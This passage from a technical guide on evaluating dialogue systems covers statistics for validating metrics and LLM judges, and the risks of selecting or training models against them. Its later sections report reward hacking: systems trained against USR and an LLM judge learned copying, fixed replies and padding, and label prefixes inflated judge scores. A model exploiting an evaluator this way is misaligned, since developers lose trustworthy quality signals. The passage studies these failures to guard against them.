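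$\eta^2$ was between 0.18 and 0.34 for the experts, but only between 0.006 and 0.012 for the crowd workers, which is no better than chance. The crowd workers' ratings depended instead on the news article, which accounted for 11–16% of the variance, compared with about 6% by chance. The workers tended to give similar marks to all 16 summaries of an article. Such ratings can't be used to check whether a metric ranks systems correctly, because they contain no ranking to compare with the metric's.

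The check requires no additional ratings, and any validation study with several systems can report it. But a high $\eta^2$ doesn't prove that a panel rated the intended quality. The systems in SummEval also differed in summary length ($\eta^2$ of 0.34 for the logarithm of length), so raters who judged only length would pass. A low value doesn't prove that the raters did badly either, since the systems may be equally good.

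Narayanan's study doesn't show that the experts were right, or that crowd workers are bad raters in general. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first ratings before the second, while the crowd workers rated once and independently. This difference may explain part of the gap. The study also covers only one dataset of summaries, mainly because few others keep the ratings of two panels apart. Of the 13 resources Narayanan examined, only SummEval allowed the comparison for individual outputs. Even so, a correlation with "humans" is hard to interpret unless the paper describes the raters and their instructions.

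### Calculating the correlations

Researchers should report turn-level correlation, system-level correlation and pairwise accuracy, each with a confidence interval. They often leave out these intervals, which can be very wide.

USR's turn-level correlation of 0.42 on Topical-Chat is based on 300 responses. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.32 to 0.51. With 30 responses, the interval would be 0.07 to 0.68. The formula assumes that the responses are independent, but USR's data has five responses to every context, and an odd context can affect all five. A safer method is to draw whole contexts at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, and then recalculate the correlation. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Narayanan did this with 2,000 random samples of the news articles.

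The precision of a system-level correlation depends more on the number of systems than on the number of responses. USR's system-level Pearson correlation on Topical-Chat was 0.93, but with only five sources of responses, its confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to above 0.99. With 20 sources and the same correlation, it would run from 0.82 to 0.97. Collecting more ratings of the same five sources would make each average more precise, but it wouldn't show how well the metric would score a sixth.

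Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric orders as human raters do. It is easier to interpret than a correlation because developers usually want to know how often the metric picks the better of two systems. Random guessing gives 50%. If no systems tie, pairwise accuracy equals $(\tau+1)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, so the two measures contain the same information.

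Researchers also need to decide which pairs of systems to count. King and Flanigan had twelve systems, which form 66 pairs, but counted only the pairs whose human ratings differed significantly. This left 42 pairs for naturalness (how easy the assistant is to understand and talk to) and 51 for coherence. Leaving out the other pairs makes sense because nobody knows their correct order, but it also removes the closest comparisons, which are common in tuning. The resulting accuracy therefore applies only to fairly clear differences.

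### When the measures disagree

King and Flanigan's judge ordered all 42 pairs correctly for naturalness and 43 of 51 for coherence. The coherence result is the 84.3% accuracy mentioned earlier alongside a kappa of only 0.51. Its 95% interval would be about 72% to 92% if the pairs were independent, but one misjudged system can put up to eleven pairs in the wrong order, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

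Kappa can also be low for a reason that has little to do with the judge. It is defined as

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose that a person and a judge each give 5 out of 5 to 27 of 30 dialogues and 4 to the other three, and that they agree on 26 dialogues. Their agreement rate is 87%, but chance alone would produce 82%, so kappa is only 0.26.

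*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings for two versions of an emotional-support chatbot. For the version that read all earlier conversations, kappa was 0.57 and the ratings were identical in 70% of cases. For the version that looked up only relevant past sessions, kappa was 0.19 and Spearman's correlation was 0.20, yet the ratings were identical in 86.7% of cases. Most of the human ratings for this second version were at or near the maximum.

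Chen and colleagues argue that the low kappa is an artefact and that the high rate of identical ratings better reflects GPT-4o's quality as a judge. They are right about the kappa, but the skew towards high ratings that lowers it also inflates the rate of identical ratings. A program that gave every dialogue 5 out of 5 would also have matched the raters most of the time. With 30 dialogues, nearly all of them good, neither figure can show whether GPT-4o would give a bad one a low rating. The study needed some worse dialogues in the sample, or a rating scale that separates good replies from excellent ones.

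A judge can have a high correlation with human ratings but a low kappa if it is consistently too harsh. Han and colleagues describe an imaginary judge that follows the human ratings closely but marks every answer 0.3 points lower on a scale from 0 to 1. They give it a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45. In their study, 36 of 54 models reached the required correlation of 0.80, but nine of those then failed a test based on kappa. A judge that is equally harsh on every system still ranks them correctly, so it can be used to choose a checkpoint despite a low kappa. It would be a poor choice for deciding whether 90% of a system's answers are acceptable.

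### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures has an obvious passing threshold. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed one for LLM judges in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test checks whether the judge could replace any one human rater. It needs at least three raters who have rated the same items, ideally 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, compare the judge's rating and the omitted rater's rating with the ratings of everyone else, and note which is closer. A tie counts for both.
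2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the omitted rater ($\rho_{\text{judge}}$), and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge ($\rho_{\text{rater}}$).
3. Test whether $\rho_{\text{judge}}$ is greater than $\rho_{\text{rater}} - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the fact that a judge is cheaper than a person, so a slightly worse one may still be worth using. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
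4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

In an invented example with 100 replies, the judge is at least as close as the omitted rater on 75, and the rater is at least as close as the judge on 80. With an allowance of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the judge passes if its share is significantly above 0.60, which it is (the one-sided p-value is about 0.01). With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold rises to 0.70, and 100 replies are too few to establish that the judge's share exceeds it (p is about 0.23). Because the same ratings can lead to a pass or a fail, researchers should choose $\varepsilon$ before they see the results.

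The test is better than quoting an agreement rate because it compares the judge with real raters doing the same task and accounts for chance. Han and colleagues used a test with a similar purpose but a weaker basis. It requires a judge's average kappa to be within one standard deviation of the kappas between people, and three raters give only three such kappas for estimating that standard deviation.

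But the alternative annotator test still evaluates a judge on single items, so a judge can pass while favouring one of the systems, and a comparison based on that judge can then produce a false finding. The test's result also depends on the panel of raters. Each crowd worker in SummEval correlated with the other four at about 0.62, far above the 0.03 to 0.07 for Narayanan's judge, so that judge would presumably fail with those five workers as the panel. A pass supports using the judge in place of a member of the panel used in the test, on the same kind of material.

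### USR's perfect ranking

The abstract of the USR paper reports a system-level correlation of 1.0 with human ratings on both Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. Although this is the highest possible correlation, the strength of the evidence for the metric still needs checking.

Mehri and Eskenazi excluded the original replies from this comparison because metrics that use those replies as the reference would have scored them perfectly. That left five sources of responses for Topical-Chat and four for PersonaChat, and Yeh and colleagues confirm these counts. On Topical-Chat, four of the five sources are the same network with different settings. In "nucleus sampling", the network picks each word at random from the most likely candidates, and a higher $p$ includes more candidates.

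| Topical-Chat source | Mean human rating | PersonaChat source | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human reply | 4.80 | New human reply | 4.80 |
| Always the likeliest word | 2.76 | Sequence-to-sequence model | 3.47 |
| Nucleus sampling, $p$ = 0.3 | 2.40 | Memory network | 3.25 |
| Nucleus sampling, $p$ = 0.7 | 2.39 | Language model | 2.98 |
| Nucleus sampling, $p$ = 0.5 | 2.29 | | |

Five sources can be ranked in 120 orders and four in 24, so a metric that produced random numbers would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching the raters' order on Topical-Chat and a 1 in 24 chance on PersonaChat.

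Those odds still make the result look more impressive than it is, because the human reply is so easy to rank first. People rated it two points above the best network setting on Topical-Chat and 1.3 points above the best model on PersonaChat. A metric that ranked the human reply first and everything else at random would have an average correlation of 0.5 on Topical-Chat and 0.6 on PersonaChat. It would get a perfect 1.0 once in 24 tries on Topical-Chat and once in six on PersonaChat.

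On Topical-Chat, the three nucleus-sampling settings are also nearly tied, with ratings within 0.11 points of one another. A metric that ranked the human reply first, the setting that picks the most likely word second, and these three at random would have an average correlation of 0.8, and a perfect correlation one time in six. So the difference between 0.8 and 1.0 depends on how a metric orders these three settings.

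Other metrics in the appendix do almost as well. On Topical-Chat, BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE-L and BERTScore all reach 0.9, which means that each put one pair of neighbouring sources in the wrong order. On PersonaChat, F1 also scores 1.0, even though its turn-level correlation there is only about 0.12 to 0.14. Its system-level Pearson correlation is above 0.99, compared with 0.81 for USR, but four sources are too few to show that counting shared words is a better way to rank dialogue systems.

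Mehri and Eskenazi write that USR "significantly" outperforms all other metrics at system level, with p < 0.01. On PersonaChat, however, its Spearman correlation is no higher than F1's. They don't name the test behind the p-value. Counting the possible orders of the systems gives an exact p-value of 1/120, or 0.008, for Topical-Chat and 1/24, or 0.042, for PersonaChat. A two-sided test, which also counts the exactly reversed order, doubles these to 0.017 and 0.083. Only the one-sided figure for Topical-Chat is below 0.01, and it comes from a test against random ranking, not against other metrics.

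A likely explanation is the approximation that statistical software commonly uses for Spearman's correlation $\rho$ across $n$ systems:

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

When $\rho$ is exactly 1, the denominator is zero and $t$ is infinite, so the software returns a p-value of zero even for three or four systems. Similarly, Yeh and colleagues' tables mark Spearman correlations of 1 and −1 as statistically significant on two datasets with only two systems each. With two systems, any metric that doesn't produce a tie must have a correlation of either 1 or −1.

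When Yeh and colleagues, who include both of USR's creators, ran the released version of USR on the same Topical-Chat responses, its system-level correlation fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.9, while its turn-level correlation stayed at 0.42. We would expect this if the exact order of the near-tied settings had been luck. The ranking is decent evidence that USR scores human-written replies above those of a weak network, but hardly any evidence that it can rank competing systems.

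### New data

Yeh and colleagues tested 23 metrics on ten datasets of human ratings, and most of the metrics did best on the data their creators had first used to test them. One metric, USR, had a turn-level correlation with human ratings of 0.64 on one set of replies to conversations from the DailyDialog corpus, and 0.06 on another such set. The first set mixed human replies with those of an older kind of neural network, while the second came from two newer systems. The ratings also came from two separate studies, so the systems may not be the whole explanation. But a metric that works on a corpus can fail on it when the replies come from different systems.

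The best test of system-level ranking came from the Dialog System Technology Challenges (DSTC), a series of research competitions. People rated 40,000 replies to Twitter conversations in DSTC6 and 2,200 whole conversations between users and chatbots in DSTC9. The table gives system-level Spearman correlations for USR and four other reference-free metrics of the same period, with the number of systems in brackets.

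| Metric | Topical-Chat (5) | PersonaChat (4) | DSTC6 (20) | DSTC9 (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| USL-H | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| GRADE | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.61 | −0.48 |
| DynaEval | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.73 |
| FlowScore | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

(Yeh and colleagues print the last two counts the other way round, apparently by mistake. With eleven systems and no ties, Spearman's correlation can only take values that are 1/110 apart. All their DSTC9 figures fit this pattern and their DSTC6 figures don't.)

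USR's rankings were no longer near-perfect once there were more systems to rank. Its DSTC6 result has a 95% interval of roughly −0.32 to 0.55, so chance can't explain the whole drop. GRADE was among the best metrics on DSTC6, but its ranking of the DSTC9 systems correlated negatively with the human one. FlowScore was middling on DSTC6 and excellent on DSTC9. A developer who picked a metric by its DSTC6 results would have chosen badly for DSTC9. This is probably due in part to length, since many of the metrics got worse as the context grew, and the DSTC9 conversations average 27 turns, compared with fewer than two for the DSTC6 contexts.

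In the later DSTC10 and DSTC11 challenges, teams submitted metrics as their entries, and the organisers compared the metrics' scores with human ratings on test data that the teams hadn't seen. DSTC11 added Spanish and Chinese conversations and reworded replies, to test whether a metric's scores stayed reliable. The DSTC12 track in 2025 is the competition for smaller open models described earlier, where correlations with human ratings were low. Its size limit excluded the strongest judges, so the results show that transfer was still a problem for small judges, but not how well the strongest would have done.

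### New systems

A related problem is that strong judges can agree less with human raters when the systems improve. *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) had four language models write short supportive conversations with Japanese patients who have chronic illnesses. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated 100 conversations from each model on seven qualities, and three crowd workers also rated each conversation. Gemini's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.37 to 0.79 for three of the models, but at −0.04 to 0.16 for the fourth, OpenAI's o3-pro, where the correlation could be calculated.

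Gemini gave o3-pro an average of at least 4.97 out of 5 on every quality. On three qualities, it gave every conversation a 5, so no correlation could be computed. The crowd workers' averages were between 3.87 and 4.57. She and colleagues found that in the conversations where the ratings differed most, o3-pro had offered polite and constructive advice, which Gemini rated highly, while the crowd workers wanted it to acknowledge the patient's distress first.

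This changed which model ranked first on harmlessness. Gemini rated o3-pro well above DeepSeek, by 5.00 to 4.32, but the crowd workers slightly preferred DeepSeek, by 4.30 to 4.21. They also preferred DeepSeek on how secure the replies would make a patient feel. The differences in the human ratings are small and could be due to chance, but they don't support Gemini's large gap. Yet the usual summary figures for harmlessness look good. The system-level Pearson correlation is 0.93, and Gemini ordered five of the six pairs of models as the crowd workers did, all except the top two.

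A validation study on the two weaker models alone would not have revealed this. Developers who use a judge to choose between successive versions face a similar problem, because each version is supposed to be better than those in the original study. They should collect new human ratings whenever they move to a new domain, a new user group or a clearly stronger model, and include the new system's outputs in the sample. Between studies, they can easily check the spread of the judge's scores. If nearly all of them are at the maximum, the scores no longer distinguish the best systems from one another.

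## Selecting and tuning models with a metric

Building a dialogue system involves many small choices, such as which checkpoint to keep, how to word the prompt and how long the replies should be. A validated metric can rank the options for each choice within minutes. However, part of the top-ranked option's lead is usually due to chance, and training a system directly on a metric can raise the score while making the conversation worse.

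### A procedure for choosing between versions

The following procedure limits both problems.

1. Fix the metric. For an LLM judge, record the exact model version, prompt and settings, and rescore every candidate if any of them changes.
2. Set aside some conversations for the final test, and tune only on the others.
3. Score every candidate on the same contexts.
4. Make a shortlist of all the candidates whose scores are too close to the leader's to tell apart.
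5. Ask people to read samples from the shortlisted candidates, without telling them which system wrote which.
6. Try new candidates and repeat, but stop when the readers no longer see an improvement, even if the metric is still rising.

The organisers of ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot competition, protected their final test data by keeping it hidden and letting each team submit at most once a month (Dinan, Logacheva et al., *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, 2019). Using an LLM judge requires a further data split, because developers usually tune the judge's prompt too. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends tuning the prompt on different conversations from the human-rated ones later used to measure the judge's errors. Rewording the prompt after reading even a few disagreements between the judge and human raters counts as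 tuning.

Using the same contexts makes comparisons more precise, because a difficult context lowers every candidate's score. If single scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and two candidates' scores on the same context correlate at $r$, the standard error of the difference between their averages over $n$ contexts is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $r = 0.5$ and 200 shared contexts, the standard error of the difference is 0.07. With separate contexts for each candidate, $r$ would be 0 and the standard error would be 0.10, so the team would need 400 dialogues per candidate to get back to 0.07.

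A simple rule is to shortlist every candidate within two standard errors of the leader. The shortlist can be long, typically including about 16 of 20 equally good candidates. The team can then pick the cheapest or fastest, or score more dialogues. In the example above, the team would need about 800 dialogues for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 between two candidates.

Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, added an intermediate stage of human evaluation. They had each chatbot talk to itself, so that nobody needed to spend time chatting with it, and asked people which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. They collected about 140 judgments for each pair of versions and tested only the finalists in full conversations with people. With 140 judgments, a split has to reach roughly 60 to 40 before chance becomes an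 unlikely explanation, so this stage can detect large improvements but not small ones.

### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose a team tests 20 candidates that are in fact equally good. It scores 200 dialogues from each, and single scores have a standard deviation of 1. Each candidate's average then has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.071. Some averages will be too high and some too low, and the team will pick the highest. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 averages is typically 1.87 standard errors above its true value:

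$$1.87 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.13$$

If the team compares this winner with last month's equally good version, which it scored only once, it will see a false improvement of 0.13 on average. Using the same contexts reduces this to about 0.09 if scores correlate at 0.5. The false improvement grows slowly with the number of candidates. With independent errors, it would be 0.08 for five candidates and 0.18 for 100. A team that tries 20 prompts a week reaches 100 in five weeks, and may not think of them all as one comparison. Choosing the best of many checkpoints from a single training run has the same effect.

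The remedy is to score the winning system again on conversations that weren't used to choose it. Its average score will usually fall, which doesn't mean anything is wrong with the system.

Rescoring on new conversations removes the luck but not the metric's own errors. The top-scoring candidate also tends to be one that the metric overrates. Suppose, in another invented example, that real quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 across 20 candidates, that the metric's average error for each candidate has the same standard deviation, and that each candidate gets 200 dialogues as before. If quality, metric error and luck are independent and normally distributed, the top scorer will on average score 0.30 above the candidates' mean. Real quality accounts for 0.12 of this, metric error for another 0.12, and luck for the remaining 0.06, which is the only part that rescoring removes.

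The metric was still useful here. Selecting with a perfect metric would have yielded a candidate 0.19 better than average, and selecting with the flawed one achieved more than half of that gain. This supports using imperfect metrics for tuning, but a team that reported the chosen candidate's lead in metric score as the size of its improvement would overstate it by a factor of about 2.5.

### Eight prompts and 20 messages

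In an example from Arawjo that uses real data, a developer writes eight prompts for Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to sort messages into categories. The prompts range from a bare instruction to ones with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The developer tests all eight on 20 messages, charts the results and picks the prompt with the tallest bar.

To find out how often a small sample favours the wrong prompt, Arawjo ran the prompts on 120 hand-labelled support requests, treated the results on all 120 as the truth, and then drew 5,000 random samples of 20 requests. A sub-optimal prompt scored highest in 43% of the samples. The score was whether the model chose the correct category, so the metric made no errors of its own and sampling noise alone caused the wrong choices.

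A 43% error rate is far better than guessing, which would miss a single best prompt seven times out of eight. The rate also includes any choice that was nearly as good as the best. The bigger danger is that the chart makes the choice look certain. In one draw, two prompts tied for the lead at 65% correct, but the 95% confidence interval for each ran from 43% to 82%, a range that easily includes the bare instruction's score of 50%.

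Ordinary error bars don't fix the method. When Arawjo drew bars of one standard error, the prompts' bars separated in only 0.1% of draws. A more careful comparison of all 28 pairs also found almost no differences on 20 messages, and ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws. On 80 messages, it ruled out the worst prompt in 97% of draws, along with about two of the other seven, and never discarded the best one in 1,500 draws. Small tests are therefore better at eliminating bad candidates than at finding the best, which is why the procedure above keeps a shortlist.

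### Testing metrics as selectors

A metric's correlation with human ratings is indirect evidence that it will help select good models. Zhou and Xu (2020), in *Learning to Compare for Better Training and Evaluation*, tested this directly. They trained models to write stories and chat replies, and used five metrics to choose between versions. The versions differed in their hyperparameters in ten comparisons and in when training stopped in ten others. Twenty graduate students then rated 20 outputs from each chosen model on a scale from 1 to 5.

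The metrics were BLEU, perplexity, ADEM, a classifier for telling human text from machine text, and Zhou and Xu's own metric. Their metric is a language model that compares two responses to the same context and predicts which is better or whether they are tied. They trained it mainly on pairs that needed no human rating, such as a human reply and a machine reply, or replies from an early and a late checkpoint of the same model. A scoring system like the one used in chess turns the comparisons into a ranking.

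| Metric | Best hyperparameters chosen (of 10) | Best stopping point chosen (of 10) | Average human rating, hyperparameters | Average human rating, stopping points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Xu's metric | 8 | 9 | 3.14 | 3.41 |
| ADEM | 5 | 6 | 3.03 | 3.29 |
| Human-or-machine classifier | 4 | 4 | 2.92 | 3.23 |
| BLEU | 2 | 3 | 2.75 | 3.15 |
| Perplexity | 3 | 3 | 2.77 | 3.11 |

With four or five options in each comparison, random choices would be right two or three times in ten. Choosing by BLEU or perplexity did no better. These two metrics also had the weakest model-level correlations with human ratings, while the metric with the strongest correlation led to the best choices. This is good evidence that it is worth validating a metric before using it to select models.

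The 0.11 gap between the winning metric and ADEM is less convincing. Each average covers about 200 ratings, so if single ratings had a standard deviation near 1, a gap of that size could easily be chance, while the 0.39 gap between the winning metric and BLEU could not. The students' choice of the "best" version was also noisy because each model had only 20 ratings, the same problem as with Arawjo's tallest bar. Zhou and Xu also trained both their metric and ADEM on extra ratings from the same 20 students, an advantage the other three metrics didn't have.

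ConvAI2 tested selection by metric on a larger scale. Twenty-three teams entered chatbots trained to play an assigned persona, and the organisers ranked them on three automatic metrics: perplexity, F1, and how often the system picked the real next line from 20 candidates. The top seven teams qualified for a human evaluation, but one withdrew. Crowd workers held 100 short conversations with each of the six remaining systems and rated how much they enjoyed each conversation from 1 to 4.

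| Entry | Automatic rank | F1 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | 6 | 17.8 | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | 7 | none | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 5 | 16.9 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 3 | 16.0 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 2 | 18.4 | 1.60 |
| Organisers' baseline | not ranked | 11.9 | 2.44 |

Hugging Face won on all three automatic metrics, but people clearly preferred Lost in Conversation. The entry that placed second on the automatic metrics ranked last in the human evaluation. Across the six finalists, the rank correlation between the automatic and human rankings is −0.31. The organisers' baseline had one of the lowest F1 scores in the competition but got a higher human rating than three of the finalists.

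To find out why Hugging Face had lost, two people reread a sample of the conversations without knowing which system was which. Both also preferred Lost in Conversation, and they often complained that Hugging Face's system asked too many questions. In 100 conversations, it began a reply with a word such as "what" or "how" 107 times, compared with 12 times for people. None of the three metrics could have detected this habit, because they score one reply at a time and a question is often a good reply. Dinan and colleagues call this explanation tentative.

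The result is weaker evidence against metrics than it first appears, because a correlation among finalists leaves out the 16 entries already eliminated on the metrics, many of which were probably worse. Dinan and colleagues say that they could hardly have chosen finalists without automatic metrics. They also shortlisted generously, ranking each entry by its best result on any of the three metrics. Lost in Conversation, the eventual winner, qualified because it had the third-highest F1. Human judges would not have evaluated it if only the top three in the automatic ranking had gone through.

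### Perplexity and the choice of words

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts human-written replies, was a poor guide for choosing models in Zhou and Xu's test but predicted human ratings very well in another study from the same year. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) introduced Google's chatbot Meena and trained versions that differed in size, architecture and length of training. Crowd workers marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Each version's human score was the average of the percentage of replies marked sensible and the percentage marked specific. Perplexity explained 93% of the variation in this score between versions.

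The two studies probably disagree because they compared different things. The versions of Meena differed in many ways but shared their training data and decoding (the method of turning a model's word probabilities into a reply), so a large difference in perplexity reflected a large difference in how well the model had learned to converse. Zhou and Xu compared a few settings of one model at a time. The differences between those settings were presumably smaller, and the study had only 20 ratings per model to detect them.

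Even for Meena, perplexity did not reflect the last stage of improvement. The version with the lowest perplexity scored 72% in human evaluation. The developers then adjusted the decoding and, after noticing that replies repeated earlier turns in about a third of conversations, added a rule that discarded such replies. These changes raised the score to 79%, closing half the gap to the 86% that people achieved. Perplexity stayed the same because it depends only on the model's predictions, not on how the system uses them.

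Roller and colleagues found a still larger effect of decoding. When they set a minimum reply length of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, people preferred it to the same model without a minimum by 83% to 17%. A model with 9.4 billion parameters had lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion model, but people found the smaller model more engaging in 56% of direct comparisons. This lead is narrow, and the two models were almost level on which sounded more human, so the result mainly shows that lower perplexity may bring no benefit that users notice.

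Decoding settings can also change which model wins a comparison. In an early comparison without the minimum length, people preferred a system that retrieves human-written replies over a small model that generates its own, by 67% to 33%. After Roller and colleagues set the minimum length, people preferred the generative model by 71% to 29%. Developers should therefore give each kind of model a fair amount of tuning before comparing them, or they may drop the better one.

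These studies all predate LLM judges, and few studies since then seem to have had people rate the versions that a judge selected. King and Flanigan's judge of coding assistants had high pairwise accuracy, which suggests that a good judge today would choose much better than BLEU did, at least when the candidates clearly differ. A 2026 study of training against a judge, described below, gives more direct evidence, and its results are much worse.

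### Training a system to raise its score

When developers use a metric to choose between 20 candidates, it can only mislead them by rewarding errors that one of the candidates already makes. If they instead train a system to raise its score, the training can produce replies that no ordinary system would write, including some that the metric badly overrates.

Some metrics can be exploited without any training. During ConvAI2, the organisers found that answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like" gave an F1 of 19.6, just above Hugging Face's winning 19.5. This works because the words are common. If a human reply has ten words and two of them are in this nine-word string, F1 is 21. Mehri and Eskenazi's string of common tokens, described earlier, used the same trick on another corpus. Anyone who read one of these replies would see the problem at once, but it doesn't show in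 the average score.

A milder version of the problem appeared in Meena. The system generated several candidate replies at random and sent the one the model rated most probable. Choosing from 20 candidates instead of sending the first raised the human score by about ten points, but choosing from 400 made the replies less sensible than choosing from 20. Adiwardana and colleagues also tried beam search, which looks for the most probable reply more systematically. For the question "Why do you like the ocean?", its top ten replies included several versions of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Only people could detect the failure in both cases, because extra candidates could never lower the probability of the reply that the system sent.

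In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) optimized much more strongly for metric scores. They used reinforcement learning to further train Blenderbot, a chatbot from Roller and colleagues' project. The chatbot replied to a context, a metric scored the reply, and the training made high-scoring replies more likely. Each run had 7,500 updates. To find each metric's weaknesses, Deriu and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times and kept the run with the highest score.

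The systems ended up giving the same reply to every context, copying the conversation, or inserting a few copied words into a template. The table shows the results on PersonaChat for USR, its two main parts and three other metrics that need no reference answer.

| Metric used as reward | What the trained system wrote | Its score | Score of human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR, complete | Near-copies of earlier turns | 7.54 | 7.51 |
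| USR, fluency part | One reply about being "a stay at home mom" | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| USR, retrieval part | One reply about loving music | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| ATT | Exclamation marks, asterisks and swearing | 0.81 | 0.002 |
| MAUDE | Two questions about work and free time | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| BlenderLM | One reply that asks about hobbies | 0.25 | 0.15 |

In five of the six cases, the trained system scored at least as high as human replies. Copying the context as the reply scored even higher on the complete USR, at 8.93. The retrieval part learned to separate real replies from random ones, and real replies usually share words with the conversation, so it scores a copy as highly relevant. Copying also makes each blanked-out word easy to predict from the context, which probably explains the copy's high fluency score.

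Validating the metrics against human ratings would have caught only some of these problems. ATT's correlation with human ratings on this corpus was −0.10, so a careful team wouldn't have used it. But USR had the highest correlation, up to about 0.6, on all three corpora that Deriu and colleagues used, and training against it still led to copying. A validation study covers the kinds of reply that ordinary systems produce, and few systems repeated the user's words before being trained against USR.

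Some of the fixed replies were also sensible by themselves. In a corpus about emotional experiences, the system trained on BlenderLM learned to say "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" This is a reasonable response to many sad stories, and a rater who saw it once might give it a high mark. The repetition is visible only when someone reads several conversations together, so a metric that scores each response separately can't detect it.

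The experiment was a deliberate attack on USR, with far more opportunity to exploit the metric than ordinary selection gives, so it doesn't show that using USR to choose between a few checkpoints would produce a model that parrots text. It is more relevant to developers who use a metric as a training reward. The result led Mehri and colleagues to call for metrics that don't give high scores to poor responses.

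### Training against an LLM judge

Stronger judges have fixed some of these weaknesses. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics*, Vasselli and Watanabe replaced real replies with deliberately bad ones and counted how often a metric scored the bad reply at least as high as the real one. When the bad reply was a copy of the previous turn, this happened 67% of the time with UniEval, a smaller model trained to rate text, and 60% with GPT-3.5, but only 1% with GPT-4. But when the real reply was kept and "agent:" was put in front of it, GPT-4 scored it at least as high as the original 67% of the time, compared with 8% for UniEval. These figures include ties, so GPT-4 may have ignored the label. However, Vasselli and Watanabe cite a team that gained five places in a 2023 competition for tutoring systems by putting "teacher:" before every reply, because another metric, DialogRPT, gave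 labelled replies higher scores.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation, using an LLM judge's scores as the reward. For each context, the model wrote 16 replies, and the judge scored each on how close it was in meaning to the person's real reply and how much of the real reply's information it included. Training then made the better-scoring replies more likely. One version of the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, and another replied immediately.

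The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.8 out of 2 for the model with reasoning and 1.4 for the one without. Gandhi and colleagues also tracked the average log probability that each model assigned to people's real replies, where higher is better. This fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and to −10.2 with it, so the model with the better judge scores had become much worse at predicting people's replies.

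That fall alone wouldn't prove that the replies were worse, since a model can write well without writing as people do in this corpus. The human evaluation confirmed that they were. Two people saw 100 contexts, each with a real reply and a model's reply, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply. The original model won 36.5% of these comparisons, while neither judge-trained model won any. The judge-trained models' replies were long and over-accommodating, with needless affirmations and side details. The scoring rules probably encouraged this, because a longer reply is more likely to include the information the judge checks for.

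Gandhi and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to exploit the judge instead of doing the task. They usually got a similar result with other scoring rules. However, the judge had only 3 billion parameters and was the same model as the one being trained. A much stronger judge would probably be harder to exploit. The training did include a standard safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, but at a very low weight of 0.001.

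Training on the people's real replies, with no judge, worked much better, raising the win rate to 47.25%. A version that also learned which reasoning helped to predict those replies reached 49.75%, almost level with people. A team with enough good human replies may therefore not need a judge as a training reward.

### Warning signs and remedies

Developers can easily track reply length for every version. A change in length can be an improvement. When Roller and colleagues set a minimum length, the average reply rose from 9.5 to 21.3 tokens, close to the 18 that people used with one another, and users much preferred the longer replies. But when a score and the average length rise together, developers should compare replies of similar length or ask people whether the extra words help.

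A judge that favours length can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo simulated a team that adds style rules to make an assistant's feedback shorter and plainer. The change improves the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge's preference for long text almost exactly cancels the gain. Over 60 practice sessions, the judge's average score falls by 0.08 points, so the team would probably drop the new rules. The judge agrees well with human ratings overall (an intraclass correlation of 0.83), so an ordinary validation study would have looked reassuring. Combining the judge's scores with human ratings of 15 sessions under each version recovered most of the gain.

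Repeated phrasing is also easy to check, and people may miss it in short conversations. In 100 conversations, Roller and colleagues' best chatbot used the phrase "do you have" 110 times, compared with six times in the same number of human turns. They trained a version that repeated itself less, but raters found it no more engaging. Roller and colleagues attributed this to the conversations being short. In ConvAI2, only 86% of the replies from the system that won the human evaluation were unique, compared with 99% for people. Someone who used either system every day would probably notice the repetition.

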